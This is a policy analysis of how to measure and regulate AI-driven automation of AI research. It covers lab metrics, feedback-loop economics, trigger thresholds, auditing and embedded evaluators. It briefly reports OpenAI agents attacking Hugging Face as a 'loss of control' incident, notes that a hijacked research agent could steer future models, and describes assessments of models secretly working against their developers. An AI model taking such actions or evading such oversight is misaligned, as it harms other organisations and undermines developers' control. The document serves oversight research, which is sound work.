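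In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. One week can't show a trend, and Business Today adds that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on computing power.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI published its figures eleven days before Anthropic did, but it measured different things. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday by a person, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

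These figures record how much work OpenAI gives its agents. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, they don't show that an agent-workday is worth a day of a researcher's time. An agent that spends the night on a dead end still adds to the total, and five agents trying to fix the same fault add five times as much as one.

OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It says that this rose along with the use of Codex, but that its computing power had grown significantly too. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels, and attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for such problems. One of those teams stopped holding sessions so that it could work on other improvements. This drop in requests for help is a less formal sign than the experiment count, but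 it may be more informative, because the office hours weren't set up to measure automation and people had little reason to distort the result.

Task success rates come closer to measuring research progress. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that the agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may well include the most open-ended research.

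These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies, because the companies treat human corrections differently. On Anthropic's scale, AI can count as leading a task even if a person corrects its course. OpenAI would record the same correction as an intervention. A four-hour task with one correction could therefore look like evidence of AI's independence at Anthropic and of its dependence on people at OpenAI.

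### Why a rising share can mean little extra output

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of tasks AI leads and the speed of research can change by very different amounts.

Suppose a project has 100 tasks and takes people 1,000 hours. Ninety of the tasks are routine and take 2 hours each. The other ten, such as deciding which line of research to pursue, take 82 hours each. Suppose also that people spend a tenth as long on a task once AI leads it, and that only the shortage of people's time limits output.

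| Tasks that AI leads | Share of all tasks | Hours of people's time | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 26 routine tasks | 26% | 953 | 1.05 times |
| All 90 routine tasks | 90% | 838 | 1.19 times |
| All 100 tasks | 100% | 100 | 10 times |

When AI leads 90 percent of the tasks, output has risen by only 19 percent, because people still spend 820 hours on the other 10 percent. Once AI leads those tasks too, output grows more than eightfold, but the index rises by ten points. Chan and colleagues warn that the metrics could barely change when AI removes the last bottleneck, which is when a warning would matter most.

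The index would be more useful if it weighted each task by the hours people used to spend on it. In the third row, it would then be 18 percent instead of 90, making it clear that most of the work was still to come. The weights would need regular updating, though, because researchers' work changes as AI takes over parts of it.

The example probably understates the speedup at Anthropic. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is far above the 5 percent gain in the second row. One likely reason is that Claude also saves time on the many tasks where it only collaborates.

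### Who would report, how often and to whom

Developers hold nearly all the data, so most of the measuring would fall to them. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with figures that are easy to produce, such as staff numbers, the uses of computing power and the capital share. Outside organisations can estimate some of these from public sources such as LinkedIn, and design standard surveys and time-tracking tools. Governments would set up a confidential system for the more sensitive figures, including subversion incidents and AI's part in major decisions, and might publish only industry-wide totals.

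IFP prefers public disclosure in most cases. It wants companies to publish information on the general science of AI, their models' research abilities, how much they have automated internally, how they manage the risks, and the documents that set out how their models should behave. It thinks worries about trade secrets are manageable, partly because the leading companies already know most of the industry-level technical facts.

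But IFP would leave the first three kinds of disclosure voluntary and have Congress require only those about risk management, incidents and model behaviour. OpenAI goes further and argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Chan and others, including Anthropic's Jack Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a paper that governments be able to see how far companies have automated AI research. Support from people at two rival companies makes it harder to argue that such reporting is impractical.

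In RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no systematic reporting on the share of research that companies have automated, the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. They also offer a taxonomy of the activities that bear on recursive self-improvement, along with policy options meant to work whether progress is fast or slow.

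Anthropic's index is a voluntary start on the first of these. The third would be the most valuable because it would relate automation to better models rather than to more activity. It would also be the hardest to measure, since many people and AI systems often work on a successful idea before it reaches a training run.

RAND's October paper also treats research agents as a security problem that already exists. These agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so someone who took control of an agent could quietly influence the next generation of models. This is another reason to keep lists of what agents may do, even if they aren't yet speeding up research very much.

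*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an earlier RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), argues that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI's abilities grow rapidly in the late 2020s, and recommends following several indicators in real time. Anthropic's figures support this recommendation. If the company had reported only each February, it would have published a figure below 1 percent in 2026 and nothing more until 2027.

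The study also explains that companies may not publish their figures on their own, because doing so may help competitors or attract regulators. It therefore suggests a shared voluntary commitment or an information-sharing arrangement run with the government's help.

### Testing whether staff understand the work

None of these figures measure whether researchers still understand what AI produces for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing this directly. An independent auditor, preferably one embedded in the company, picks an important piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. The people responsible must then explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

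Somebody on the team must understand each key part, but no one person has to understand them all. The auditor expects team members to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and how the team did the work, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

A team that fails must stop developing that piece of work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

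There is some evidence that understanding does suffer. In randomised experiments in 2026, Shen and Tamkin found that using AI left developers who were learning a new programming library worse at understanding code and finding faults in it, with no significant gain in efficiency on average. In leading open-source AI projects analysed in the audit proposal, people left fewer review comments per line as the volume of code grew. Neither result necessarily applies to frontier developers, since experts may lose less than learners do and reviewers can discuss code elsewhere. But the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said of his own work that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

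OpenAI's intervention rate is the closest published substitute for such an audit, but only a rough one, because a researcher can see that a result looks wrong and tell the agent to try again without understanding the code.

A team could pass every audit while the pace of progress doubled, so audits wouldn't replace measures of speed. They also depend on the auditor's judgment, and a company in a hurry would have a strong incentive to dispute a failing grade. Still, they would be a much better check than a rule requiring human approval, because a person can approve work without reading it.

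### Reports that oblige nobody to act

A developer could publish all 14 of Chan and colleagues' metrics every month, see them all get worse, and carry on as before. According to the audit proposal, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its published figures would lead it to limit its research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute has begun working with developers, evaluators and governments to agree on thresholds and what should happen when a company reaches them.

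Advocates of monitoring reply that nobody can choose a sensible threshold without data. Chan and colleagues expect policymakers to use the metrics to match their rules to the actual pace of automation. Anthropic's repeated changes to its research threshold suggest the advocates have a point, because the company was setting levels before it had a good way to measure how close it was to them.

Monitoring can also show whether a control is working. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. Those figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI had moved most of the computing power it took from Astra-class work to other research, and monitoring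 Astra alone would not have shown this.

A worrying figure could also trigger a milder response than a halt. RAND's forecasting study suggests that if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's evaluator, to prepare guidelines with risk thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider steering staff and computing power away from automated research and towards safety, defences and practical uses of existing AI.

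These are good reasons to start monitoring now, but they give little reason to expect a firm response later. Even under IFP's plan, officials would only have to *consider* acting once a threshold was crossed.

A mandatory response would create a different problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. If a law imposed restrictions once AI led half of a company's research, the company would have a strong incentive to rate doubtful tasks as AL3 instead of AL4. Its research spending would be harder to understate because it already has to record it for tax purposes, but spending is a much weaker measure of how independently AI is working.

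## How much progress happens before each approach acts

Monitoring and threshold controls both take time to produce a response, and AI systems keep improving in the meantime. How much they improve depends on whether AI's help with research builds on itself or fades.

### When the loop feeds itself

Economists summarise the strength of the loop as the return to research, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. Software efficiency is how much useful work an AI system gets from a given amount of computing power.

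Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries, and companies usually make up for this by hiring. Once AI does the research, better software also helps, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Whether this is enough to make up for the growing difficulty depends on *r*.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Each time efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same time and the pace stays constant. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, so it arrives in 71 percent of the time. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

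2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Above 1, progress accelerates. Below 1, AI still gives research a boost, but the boost fades unless the company adds chips or people.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how quickly software progress could accelerate if AI did all the research. They assume that efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months and that *r* is about 1.4, based on an average of published estimates. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. After about 17 months, software progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

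That result also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. The estimates behind it imply that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries arrive about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate of discovery, the same *r* would give a tenfold pace after about 23 months. Chan and colleagues also assume that *r* stays constant and that nothing else holds research back, though they accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

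### What the estimates say

Nobody has measured *r* inside a company where AI does all the research. Researchers estimate it from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares Tadepalli's own estimate with earlier ones, including estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for two fields of AI. The ranges are 90 or 95 percent intervals.

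| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and even that estimate may be too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some software improvements work only at a large scale, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more chips. The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better scaffolds. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which is a crude measure of the effort inside a few secretive companies.

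Tadepalli also thinks a single *r* hides an important distinction. A better model might do the same research tasks with less computing power, which he calls efficiency, or do tasks that previously needed a person, which he calls capability. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, the returns on efficiency and capability must both be above 1. If only efficiency improved, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, which would limit the pace of progress. If only capability improved, AI would take on more tasks with the same chips, leaving less computing power for each task.

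His central estimate of *r* for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the required 1. It reflects AI models becoming about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4 times a year. His estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 also includes 1. When he drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

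The capability estimate is probably the weaker of the two. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons, assuming that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. But Anthropic's models were weakest at deciding what to investigate, and a decision can be hard even when it is quick to make.

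His most useful finding for monitoring is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs exactly would remove 24 percent. If a regulator could ask companies for only one figure, the rate at which their models are becoming cheaper to run might therefore be more useful than the share of their code that AI writes.

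### When computing power is scarce

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

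How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if it easily can, the condition is still roughly that *r* exceeds 1. If it can't, the condition is far stricter. Each discovery would have to make later discoveries so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff and no help from AI. Studies of industries from farming to computer chips have instead found that steady progress has needed more and more research.

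The data don't show which case applies. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. A company can also weaken the bottleneck by buying more chips, but that would slow the loop to the speed at which people can build chip factories and data centres.

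### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the present, when AI does only part of the research. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress with no growth in staff or computing power. This happens if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable models, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

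One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because algorithms improved roughly threefold a year while staff and computing power also roughly tripled. It puts the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the three numbers to multiply to more than 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

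Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9 percent per point. At that rate, research effort doubles every eight points, but a self-sustaining loop would need it to double every five.

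Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. Their estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did.

Different estimates can easily push the result either way. In a note on how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers, Kwa (2026) concludes from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled the researchers' output, although some of his METR colleagues disagree. A gain of just over twofold would mean only about 4 percent per point. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of training is counted. At that rate, the loop would require only about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent found by Cunningham and colleagues would be enough.

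In a METR (2026) note, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. "Not yet" is a fair reading of the evidence they had, but it doesn't justify less vigilance from regulators.

METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled doesn't prove them wrong either. Anthropic was still adding chips and people, which made its models more capable and so more useful in research. The acceleration would be self-sustaining only if it continued after Anthropic stopped adding them.

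There are also reasons to expect a boost to fade. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly takes the fruit within its reach, and then progress depends on the higher branches. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum speed can at most double in speed, however good the agent is. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which one part of the process improves quickly until the parts that AI can't improve limit further progress.

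### Why the tipping point may be hard to see

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) borrows from epidemiology the idea that a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. Its "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further research becomes. It counts only the gains that survive testing and reach the next model. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects gradually die out.

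A company can pass a reproduction number of 1 without its progress looking unusual, because amplification just above 1 is slow. It can also make very fast progress while still below 1 by spending heavily on chips and staff. In Burtsev's model, that spending makes everything happen sooner without changing the reproduction number. A threshold based on the pace of progress can therefore fail to trigger when a self-amplifying loop starts, or trigger because of heavy spending alone.

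The length of a development cycle also limits how fast progress happens. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect needs at least ten months to double. Faster cycles would shorten this time, which is a good reason to monitor how quickly a lab finding reaches the next model.

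Several companies can form a self-amplifying system together even if none of them does so alone. One company's discovery improves a rival's tools, and the rival's work then helps the first company. A regulator who examined each company separately would find none above 1, which is one of the better arguments for collecting the same figures from the whole industry.

Burtsev has no measurements of the main quantities in his model, so its dates are illustrations. They do show that feedback from AI can speed up progress a great deal even if the boost fades. In a scenario where the reproduction number never reaches 1, this feedback brings his highest capability threshold forward from year 96 to year 74.

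### An illustrative model of delay

A simple model can illustrate how much an earlier trigger helps, though it isn't a forecast. It assumes that the acceleration factor starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months, and that detection and response together take 12 months after the factor reaches the trigger.

A trigger set at 2 fires in month 12, so the response takes effect in month 24. A trigger set at 1.4, close to Davidson's first warning sign, fires just before month 6, and the response takes effect at about month 18.

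The next step is to count how much progress happens before the response, in months of progress at the old pace, or "baseline months". If the factor doubles every *D* months, it is 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* months. Adding up the pace from month 0 to month *T*, when the response takes effect, gives

baseline months of progress = (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)

When *D* is 12, the first part is about 17.3. The second part is 4 − 1 = 3 by month 24, so about 52 baseline months of progress happen before the trigger at 2 acts. At about month 18, the second part is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, so about 31 baseline months of progress happen before the trigger at 1.4 acts.

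| Time for the factor to double | Trigger | Response takes effect | Baseline months of progress by then | Acceleration factor by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | Month 15 | 40 | 5.6 |
| 6 months | 2 | Month 18 | 61 | 8 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | Month 18 | 31 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 2 | Month 24 | 52 | 4 |
| 36 months | 1.4 | Month 29 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 36 months | 2 | Month 48 | 79 | 2.5 |

If the factor doubles every six months, the earlier trigger brings the response forward by only three months instead of six. This still avoids about 21 baseline months of progress, because AI is improving quickly by then. Even when the early response comes, AI has already made more than three years' worth of baseline progress and is improving at nearly six times the baseline pace.

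Most of that progress happens after the factor reaches the trigger. With a 12-month doubling time, 17 of the 52 baseline months of progress come before the factor reaches 2, and the other 35 come during the 12 months people take to detect the change and respond. Cutting that delay to six months would reduce the total by about as much as lowering the trigger from 2 to 1.4. With a three-month delay, a trigger of 2 would allow 24 baseline months, fewer than a trigger of 1.4 would allow with a 12-month delay.

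Nearly four months passed between the date by which METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its threshold and the prospectus in which the company acknowledged it. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that would previously have taken nearly eight months.

Part of the delay comes from measuring progress as an average over the past year, which underestimates an acceleration that is still growing. In the 12-month example, the yearly average doesn't reach 1.4 times the old pace until the current pace is about 1.9 times. A rule triggered when the yearly average reaches 1.4 would therefore take effect at almost the same time as one triggered when the current pace reaches 2. Monthly figures on how AI is used could shorten this delay if they reliably predict faster progress.

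Knowing about the acceleration sooner is useful only if it leads to an earlier response. If a report shows a factor of 1.4 in month 6 but officials start preparing only when it reaches 2, the response still takes effect in month 24, and the 52 baseline months of progress still happen. The report would have helped if it had made a company start work on its security, because the response could then have taken less than a year.

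The assumed acceleration is fast by the standards of earlier forecasts. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster an 8 percent chance, that some two-year period before 2029 would have as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. With a 12-month doubling time, the model produces such a period between months 6 and 30. METR's findings at Anthropic make the assumed acceleration look less extreme than it did in 2025, but one doubling doesn't establish that another will follow.

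### The price of acting early

An early trigger is more likely to go off by mistake. METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, gives a rough idea of how often that would happen.

Suppose the interval reflects only sampling error, and that the error is log-normal, meaning that it multiplies the true value instead of adding to it. An estimate is then as likely to be twice the true figure as half of it. The natural logarithms of 1.5 and 2.8 differ by 0.62, and a 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.16 on the log scale. The chance of an alarm depends on how many standard deviations separate the true factor from the trigger. A true factor of 1.2 and a trigger at 1.4 are just under one standard deviation apart.

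| True acceleration factor | Chance that a trigger at 1.4 goes off | Chance that a trigger at 2 goes off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% |

A company with a true factor of 1.2 would therefore set off the lower trigger about one time in six and the higher trigger almost never. But an estimate is as likely to fall below the true figure as above it. The higher trigger would therefore miss a true factor of 2 half the time, so a company could reach the official danger level, pass the test and continue.

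Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a company with a true factor of 1.2 took four independent tests in a year, it would have about an even chance of setting off the trigger at 1.4 at least once. Requiring two high results in a row would cut the chance for any given pair of tests to about 3 percent. Real tests would share much of the same data, so requiring a second high result would reduce false alarms by less than this. Waiting three months to confirm an alarm at 1.4 would also allow about nine more baseline months of progress before the response if the factor were doubling every year.

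The choice of analysis adds further error. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumption about task difficulty, and repeating the same analysis would repeat the same error. If a poor assumption made every estimate 17 percent too high, a true factor of 1.2 would set off the trigger at 1.4 half the time instead of a sixth of the time. The log-normal curve is also an approximation, since METR's central estimate of 1.9 is a little below the middle of the interval, even on a logarithmic scale.

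The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common real acceleration is. Suppose one company in ten has a true factor of 2 and the other nine have a factor of 1.2. About 60 percent of alarms at 1.4 would be false. If half the companies had a factor of 2, only about 14 percent would be false. The early trigger is therefore least reliable when acceleration is rare, which may also be when companies are least willing to accept a costly restriction.

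Slow acceleration also weakens the case for an early trigger. If the factor takes three years to double, the trigger at 2 allows 79 baseline months of progress, but spread over four years. Each further month of waiting allows about two and a half more baseline months of progress, compared with eight in the fastest example, so officials have more time to gather better evidence. And if *r* is below 1 and the factor levels off at 1.5, a trigger at 1.4 would correctly detect the acceleration and then restrict a company whose pace was never going to double.

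## What outsiders can verify

A trigger set at 1.4 or 2 is only as reliable as the data behind the estimate, and the companies hold almost all of that data. To check the estimate, an outsider needs access to the data as well as a sound method.

To check whether a company has crossed a threshold, an outsider has to confirm one judgment, such as whether AI has doubled the company's pace. That judgment depends in part on how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. METR had eleven weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, and its staff still disagreed about the answer.

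Under monitoring, an outsider has to confirm many routine facts, such as how many researchers a company employs or how many processors ran a job. An accountant could check most of them, but it is hard to keep checking for years and to make sure the company keeps its definitions the same. An auditor can also compare these facts with one another. If a company said its agents did little research while its bill for running them tripled, the auditor would know to look into what the agents were doing.

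### What staff believe about their own speed

The easiest way to learn how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. METR tested how reliable such answers are in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took them 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

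The trial used AI tools from early 2025, and the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. It therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI slows anyone down today. The more lasting lesson is that skilled developers who had just done the work were wrong about whether they had gone faster or slower.

Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) point towards a speed-up. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that METR called this very weak evidence because of selection effects. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the people and tasks left in the experiment weren't typical. This is a problem for regulators, because the more useful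 AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it for a fair comparison.

Anthropic has no such trial to check the informal polls of October 2026, in which staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Some readers have tried to correct claims like this using METR's result. One commenter in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, a LessWrong discussion of the earlier fourfold claim, suggested that the true figure might be up to 1.5 times.

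That correction is rough. The developers in the trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the fourfold gain to 2.7 and the twelvefold gain to 8. Neither number is very reliable, because the errors of sixteen programmers in 2025 are a poor guide to how much Anthropic's researchers exaggerate now. Even a true eightfold gain for each person would be hard to reconcile with a company whose pace has roughly doubled.

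### Accurate counts that still mislead

An outsider with access to a company's code could confirm in an afternoon how many changes its engineers had merged. The count would be accurate, but it would be a poor measure of productivity.

*Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, a firm that tracks how software teams work. By May 2026 its panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per merged change had all grown several times faster than their output. A regulator who saw only the merged changes would miss the extra work they caused.

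Task shares are harder to confirm than code counts, but an auditor could check them by rating a random sample of tasks. Suppose a company says AI leads 26 percent of its research tasks, with each task counted equally. An auditor who independently rated 400 randomly chosen tasks would get a figure within about 4 percentage points of the true share 95 percent of the time. With 100 tasks, the margin would be about 9 points. Samples this small could be rated every quarter.

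Sampling by an auditor would expose a company that had chosen flattering examples, but it wouldn't settle honest disagreements about whether AI had led a task or only collaborated on it. For those, the auditor would have to rate the same borderline cases as the company and publish how often the two disagreed.

### One number for regulators, another for investors

A company has a reason to prefer a low estimate of its acceleration when it wants to avoid restrictions, and a high one when it sells shares, because a high estimate suggests that it is ahead of its rivals. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had not yet doubled the company's pace. In September its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. By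 November the company was telling investors that it had met its threshold.

All three statements could be true, since they have different dates and use different measures. Salesmanship alone doesn't explain the prospectus, because meeting a danger threshold is a risk that might put investors off. But someone who has only the statements can't tell whether they differ because the facts changed or because the audience did. Requiring a company to give regulators and investors the same figure, calculated in the same way, would remove some of the doubt.

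thezvi worries about a related problem with documents. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside its own scaling policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will write one submission for the law and another "for real". A separate legal document isn't dishonest in itself, but an auditor should ask for the one that staff actually follow.

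Monitoring depends on companies keeping thorough logs of what their agents do wrong, but those logs may be used against the companies in court. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Which steps leave a trace

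Some precursor steps are much easier to see from outside than others. The table runs from the most visible to the least.

| What an outsider wants to check | Where the evidence is | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and data centres | Sales records, electricity use, satellite images | What the company uses them for |
| Use of computing power | Logs at the company or its cloud provider | Whether people or AI directed the work |
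| Training data and AI feedback | Stored data, and logs of the computing power that produced it | How much the material improved the model |
| AI's part in chip design | Design files and engineers' accounts | How good the chip would have been without AI |
| Training code and kernels | The company's own code history | How much a change sped up research |
| Scaffolds | The company's own code history, which may change within hours | How much more work the agents can now do alone |

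Chips and data centres are the easiest to verify because outsiders can count them without much help from the company. Chipmakers keep sales records, and a large data centre needs a power connection and a building that satellites can photograph. But counting chips doesn't show how much AI helped design them, because a finished chip looks the same whether AI or a person arranged its components.

Logs of computing use are more informative, but an outsider needs permission to read them. Scheduling software records which job ran on which processors and for how long. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider will also have a record, which makes the total easier to check, but the names of the jobs still come from the company. These logs can reveal shifts like the one in OpenAI's allocation figures from August 2026, which showed computing power moving from its Astra model to other research.

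Changes to training code and scaffolds leave no outward trace. A company can rewrite its agents' scaffold overnight without changing its chips or how much electricity it uses.

Unfortunately, outsiders can generally verify less about the faster forms of feedback, so a regulator who relied on outside evidence would know least about the fastest.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Only someone working inside a company can observe the items in the lower rows of that table. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar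 access.

An evaluator with that access could read the code history and follow a training run from the start. If a new scaffold let agents finish twice as many tasks without help, the evaluator could find out within days. The evaluator could also compare the company's public statements with what its researchers tell one another.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

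NDTV says customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove them from METR's publications. This difference matters because an evaluator who can see a model's architecture, even without being able to publish it, could judge whether a new design, rather than automated research, explains faster progress. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to rely on what the staff say.

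Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is at the top level and has similar publication rights.

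Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it. Before the METR arrangement, it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work and that the two companies have had a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. Accenture would therefore struggle to meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

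### Narrower access at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a specific job. OpenAI says they will get some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, versions of models saved during training, and discussions with the staff responsible.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | A team of six for four months |
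| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey of misalignment METR proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

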